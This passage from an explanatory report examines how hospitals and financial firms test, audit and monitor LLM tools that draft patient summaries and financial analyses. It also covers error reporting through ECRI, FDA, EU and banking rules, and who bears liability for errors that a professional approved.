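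A repair can also stop working when a supplier replaces the model without telling its customers. The new model may do worse, as two later Claude models did in Panda's test of financial statements. A hospital or bank should therefore ask its supplier for the exact model version and run its test set regularly, even when its staff have changed nothing.

A changed instruction can fix one case and break others. Suppose the developer tells the model to report results from the current admission only. This fixes the potassium value, but a doctor who asks how the woman's kidney function has changed over the past year now gets only a few days of results. To catch such side effects, the developer runs the same test set before and after the change. These invented results are for 200 cases:

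| | Correct after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 178 | 6 |
| Wrong before | 14 | 2 |

Accuracy rises from 92% to 96%, but six summaries that were correct are now wrong. Someone has to read those six, because one missing allergy could matter more than several corrected dates. Both versions should also be run several times on each case, because some of the 20 differences may be random variation.

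The test cases must be able to reveal the fault. A date such as 13/05/2025 cannot be read with the month first, so some software will switch to day-first order and pass despite the fault. The set therefore needs dates from the first twelve days of a month. It should also include patients whose records the developer did not look at during the repair, since a change can work on the original case and fail on similar ones.

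The reference answers can be wrong too. Shbita and colleagues investigated a test in which several models did badly on the same questions, and found that some of the reference answers and the automatic scoring were unreliable. After they corrected the test, one model's correctness score rose from 0.74 to 0.90. A developer who trusted the original scores might have spent weeks trying to fix errors the model had not made.

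## Monitoring, incident reports and legal duties

A test set contains only the faults that someone thought to include. To find others, a hospital or financial firm has to check the tool's output in everyday use. These checks can reveal patterns that no single user could see.

### What one user cannot see

Suppose a hospital compares 1,000 summaries with the patients' records and counts those with a serious error:

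| Ward | Summaries checked | With a serious error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| Surgical | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Children's | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

A children's doctor who reads five summaries a week would find a serious error about every other week if she noticed them all. She couldn't know that this is six times the rate on the other wards, and a manager who saw only the overall 3% would miss the difference too. With 100 summaries, the true rate on the children's ward could plausibly be between 6% and 20%, but even 6% is well above the 2% found elsewhere. A bank can likewise break down its results by task, for example by separating single figures from comparisons between years.

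Small repeated errors are also easier to notice across many results. An analyst who sees growth of 9.1% instead of 10%, as in the earlier example, may assume the tool defines growth differently. A firm that checks 200 companies will find that the tool's growth figure is too low whenever revenue rose or fell. That pattern suggests a fault in the formula, which divides by the wrong year's revenue.

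A change after a model update is harder to detect. If the rate of serious errors rises from 3% to 5%, a hospital would need to check about 1,500 summaries from each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the rise from random variation. It can usually check fewer if it runs both versions on the same records.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how a university hospital in Brussels updates the assistant in its health record. The hospital first tests a new model on medical exam questions and its own standard tasks. Doctors from several specialties then use the model in their clinical work for a fixed period, and the hospital decides from their feedback whether to give it to everyone. These checks should stop an obviously worse model, but a few doctors are unlikely to notice the error rate rising from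 3% to 5%. The hospital also records which version produced each answer.

### Comparing the draft, the final version and the source

An audit of AI-drafted documents needs three texts: the draft before anyone edited it, the version that the clinician signed, and the patient's record. Suppose an auditor examines 100 summaries and finds the following:

| Comparison | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
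| Draft with record | Errors the tool made | 50 errors |
| Draft with final version | What clinicians changed | 120 edits |
| Final version with record | Errors that reach the next reader | 25 errors |

With all three texts, the auditor can work out that clinicians corrected 30 of the tool's 50 errors and added five of their own. No single comparison gives that result. For example, an auditor who saw only the 25 remaining errors could conclude that the tool was fairly accurate, although it made 50.

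The hospital therefore has to save each draft before the clinician opens it. To catch omissions, the auditor should also list the important facts in the record before reading either version. In a financial firm, the three texts would be the tool's draft, the published report and the company's filings.

At the 92 minutes per summary mentioned earlier, auditing 100 summaries this way would take more than 150 hours. An automatic checker can screen a larger sample, as long as people also check some of what it passes. Sampling more heavily from the children's ward would give a better estimate for those patients, but the hospital would then have to weight each ward's results by the number of summaries that ward produces before calculating an overall rate.

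### Why complaints do not measure errors

The Brussels hospital put a rating button beside every answer. Doctors in the one-month pilot seldom used it, and after the hospital opened the assistant to doctors, nurses and students, people used it even less:

| | Pilot | Routine use, May to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 | 1,028 |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Answers | 815 | About 20,000 |
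| Answers that users rated | 47 (5.8%) | 190 (0.9%) |
| Negative ratings | 22 (2.7%) | 100 (0.5%) |

(The number of answers in routine use assumes one for each of the 20,225 messages that users sent.)

Negative ratings fell from 2.7% of answers to 0.5%, more likely because people rated answers less often than because the tool improved. Positive ratings fell too, and negative ones still made up about half of the total. A manager who tracked only complaints might mistake the drop for a fivefold improvement. Griot and colleagues suspect that people gave more ratings in the pilot because its volunteers were unusually keen and knew that someone was watching. They also point to busy wards, the extra clicks needed to rate an answer, and answers that seemed good enough to need no comment.

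The number of complaints depends on how often the tool is wrong, how often users notice, and how often those who notice report it. Suppose all 100 negative ratings in Brussels were about errors. If users noticed and reported one error in five, the assistant made 500 errors, an error rate of 2.5%. If they reported one in 50, it made 5,000, a rate of 25%. The ratings alone cannot show which rate is closer to the true one.

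Some ratings were also misleading. Pilot users marked only one answer as a hallucination. It included the claim that doctors were considering palliative care, which was not in the record, but the doctor confirmed that it was true. Two of the 25 positive ratings came with comments describing a mistake, including a failure to reproduce the details of an eye operation, so counting only the negative ratings would have missed both mistakes.

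Complaints are still useful for finding faults. One led to the discovery that the hospital's software had not indexed pathology results correctly, so the assistant could not find them. To estimate how often errors occur, Griot and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of conversations and using a second model to look for unsafe answers.

Finance has a similar problem. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports a survey by Macabacus, which sells software to financial firms and benefits from demand for better checks. In the survey, 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, and many of them chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". The headline overstates this result, because the survey measured what individuals believed rather than what firms had sent. Still, if respondents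 are right about the unnoticed errors, firms will not learn of them from complaints.

### ECRI's reports of AI errors

When several hospitals using the same tool each see a fault only once, a shared reporting system can connect the cases. ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates patient safety, has collected reports about medical devices and other health technology through its Problem Reporting Network since 1972. In August 2026 it extended the network to errors involving AI (ECRI, 2026).

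Clinicians, hospitals and other healthcare providers can report to ECRI free of charge and in confidence. ECRI asks for reports of any case where an AI tool may have contributed to an error or created a risk, including wrong outputs that someone caught before they reached a patient. Its clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the person who sent it what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report that describes the problem and recommends what to do. Manufacturers, hospitals and regulators receive these hazard reports, so a hospital can learn about a fault that its own staff have not yet noticed.

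A report is more useful if the hospital's technical staff or the supplier adds the tool's version and a trace of the run. Reporting to ECRI does not replace reports that state or federal law requires.

ECRI surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are percentages of respondents, so they don't measure how often AI outputs are wrong, and respondents at large hospitals have more chances to see an error. The 35% who were unsure may be the most important result, because most respondents' jobs require them to know about safety problems.

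ECRI had begun to receive reports by November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, also announced a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. These measurements could provide the error rates that voluntary reports cannot, but he gave no timetable.

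### Health rules and the clinician's chance to review

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law excludes some software that helps clinicians make decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from 6 January.

Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exclusion. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must display or analyse medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a healthcare professional. Fourth, it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software (quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

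Suppose a tool recommends stopping ramipril for the woman with kidney disease. Her doctor can judge the recommendation for herself if the tool also shows the patient's latest potassium result, its date and the guideline it applied, but not from the recommendation alone. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the supplier developed and validated it.

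According to National Law Review, the FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how much the software automates, so a tool for emergency doctors who have minutes to decide is more likely to count as a device. The same 2016 law also excludes software that only stores or displays patient records from the definition of a device. Software that generates summaries also selects and interprets information, so whether it counts as a device depends largely on what the supplier intends it for.

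Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, so the FDA's device rules on testing and incident reports do not apply to it. The fourth criterion covers what the supplier designed the software to allow, and it does not require a hospital to find out whether clinicians review the evidence or how many errors they catch. The studies of human review described earlier suggest that what software allows and what clinicians do can be very different. The FDA revised the guidance without asking for public comment, and *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. It also notes that the FDA's commissioner presented the guidance as a way to promote AI, although the text never specifically mentions AI.

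European rules can treat a similar tool more strictly. The Brussels hospital notified the Belgian regulator that its assistant was a medical device in risk class IIa, built for the hospital's own use. Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation allows hospitals to make and use such devices if they meet requirements for safety, performance and quality management. The hospital must also review its experience with the device and correct problems. Manufacturers that sell devices have to report serious incidents to regulators. The regulation doesn't cover software without a medical purpose, even if a hospital uses it.

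The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024 and adds duties for high-risk systems, including accuracy, automatic logs, human oversight, instructions for users and reports of serious incidents. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. They were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. The Brussels hospital chose to follow the requirements for high-risk medical AI early.

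### Financial rules

FINRA's rules apply to American broker-dealers whatever technology they use, so a firm that uses an LLM in work the rules cover must supervise that work as it would any other. FINRA's oversight report of December 2025 suggests that firms test their tools, log prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people regularly check outputs for errors. The report does not create new legal duties, so firms have some freedom in how they meet the existing ones.

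Banks have even less specific guidance on LLMs. On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good practice for statistical models, such as testing them before use, comparing their results with real outcomes, monitoring them, and having independent experts challenge them. It applies the same principles to products from outside suppliers, even when the suppliers keep their code secret. But a footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

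The regulators' guidance on model risk is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, even for the models it covers, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised the guidance for leaving banks to work out the risks of newer AI themselves.

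The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and is one of the three regulators, partly filled this gap on 4 November by publishing a framework for its examiners. The framework follows a recent executive order in calling AI "super intelligence", but it mainly concerns generative AI and agents (OCC, 2026). Its 16 topics include human review, monitoring, testing and records for auditors. It bases its assessment of risk on the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank gives the system, and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can make payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

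That principle is sensible, but an internal draft can also do harm if a lender relies on it to approve a loan. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk levels in September.

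In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its own principles for model risk since May 2024. The US guidance defines a model as something that produces quantitative estimates. The PRA's definition also includes qualitative output, so an LLM that writes text can fall within it. The PRA expects banks to validate models independently, monitor them and make a senior manager responsible for model risk. The principles apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, which excludes many smaller banks.

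The table summarises what each set of rules requires or recommends. "Suggested" and "expected" mean that the regulator describes the step as good practice but does not make it a legal requirement.

| Rules | Accuracy testing | Logs | Human review | Explanation to users | Incident reporting | Outside the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exclusion for decision support | Not required | Not required | Must be possible | Basis of recommendations | Not required by device rules | Tools that fail a criterion; these may be devices |
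| EU device rules for a hospital's own tools | Evidence of performance required | No general rule for outputs | No general rule | Information for safe use | Hospital must review and correct problems | Software without a medical purpose |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet applied to medical devices) | Required | Required | Required | Instructions required | Required for serious incidents | Systems that are not high-risk |
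| FINRA | Suggested | Suggested, beyond existing record rules | Suggested, within required supervision | No AI-specific rule | No AI-specific rule | Firms that are not members |
| US bank guidance | Suggested | Documentation suggested | Independent challenge to the model | Users should understand its limits | None | Generative AI and agents |
| OCC framework | Topic for examiners | Topic for examiners | Topic for examiners | No new duty | No new duty | Banks the OCC does not supervise |
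| UK bank principles | Expected | Documentation expected | Independent validation of the model | Documented limits | No AI-specific rule | Banks without approved internal models |

None of the American rules in the table requires a hospital or bank to measure how often an LLM's summaries are wrong. A buyer that wants those figures has to ask for them in its contract or collect them itself.

### Who is responsible for an error that someone approved?

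When an error gets through in a discharge summary or an analyst's report, the supplier and the institution can reasonably point to the approval of the doctor or analyst who signed it. The doctor knows the patient, can open the record and can reject the draft, whereas the supplier has not met the patient and cannot control how carefully a customer reads. If suppliers had to pay for every error in a draft, professionals might also have less reason to check it. The Brussels hospital takes a similar position on its assistant, which is optional and, according to Griot and colleagues, does not alter clinical responsibilities.

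Critics reply that approval means little if the person giving it has no realistic chance of finding the error. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, warns that mistakes by tools that draft consultation notes can be hard to detect and can lead to lawsuits. Schabacker argues that even if a hospital requires a clinician to look at every X-ray that AI has interpreted, a quick glance does not show how often clinicians catch serious errors. He says the hospital must define what the reviewer should check and then audit whether the check works.

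The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, recently proposed dividing responsibility by giving doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The proposal also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Such a clause could leave a hospital paying for a supplier's fault. The AMA has an interest in limiting doctors' liability, but dividing responsibility makes sense when several parties could have prevented the same error.

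In the potassium case, the tool reported a result from May as the patient's current value in October. If the summary showed the date and the doctor had time to read it, she could fairly be expected to catch the mistake. If it showed no date, she would have had to search the patient's record, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary. She could not have known that the software misread dates, and only its developer could fix that. Of the three, only the hospital could have audited summaries across its wards and found other patients with the same error.

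Also, the doctor can reject only the summary in front of her, so someone else has to be able to switch the tool off for a whole ward and decide when it is safe to use again. Schabacker advises hospitals to decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool.
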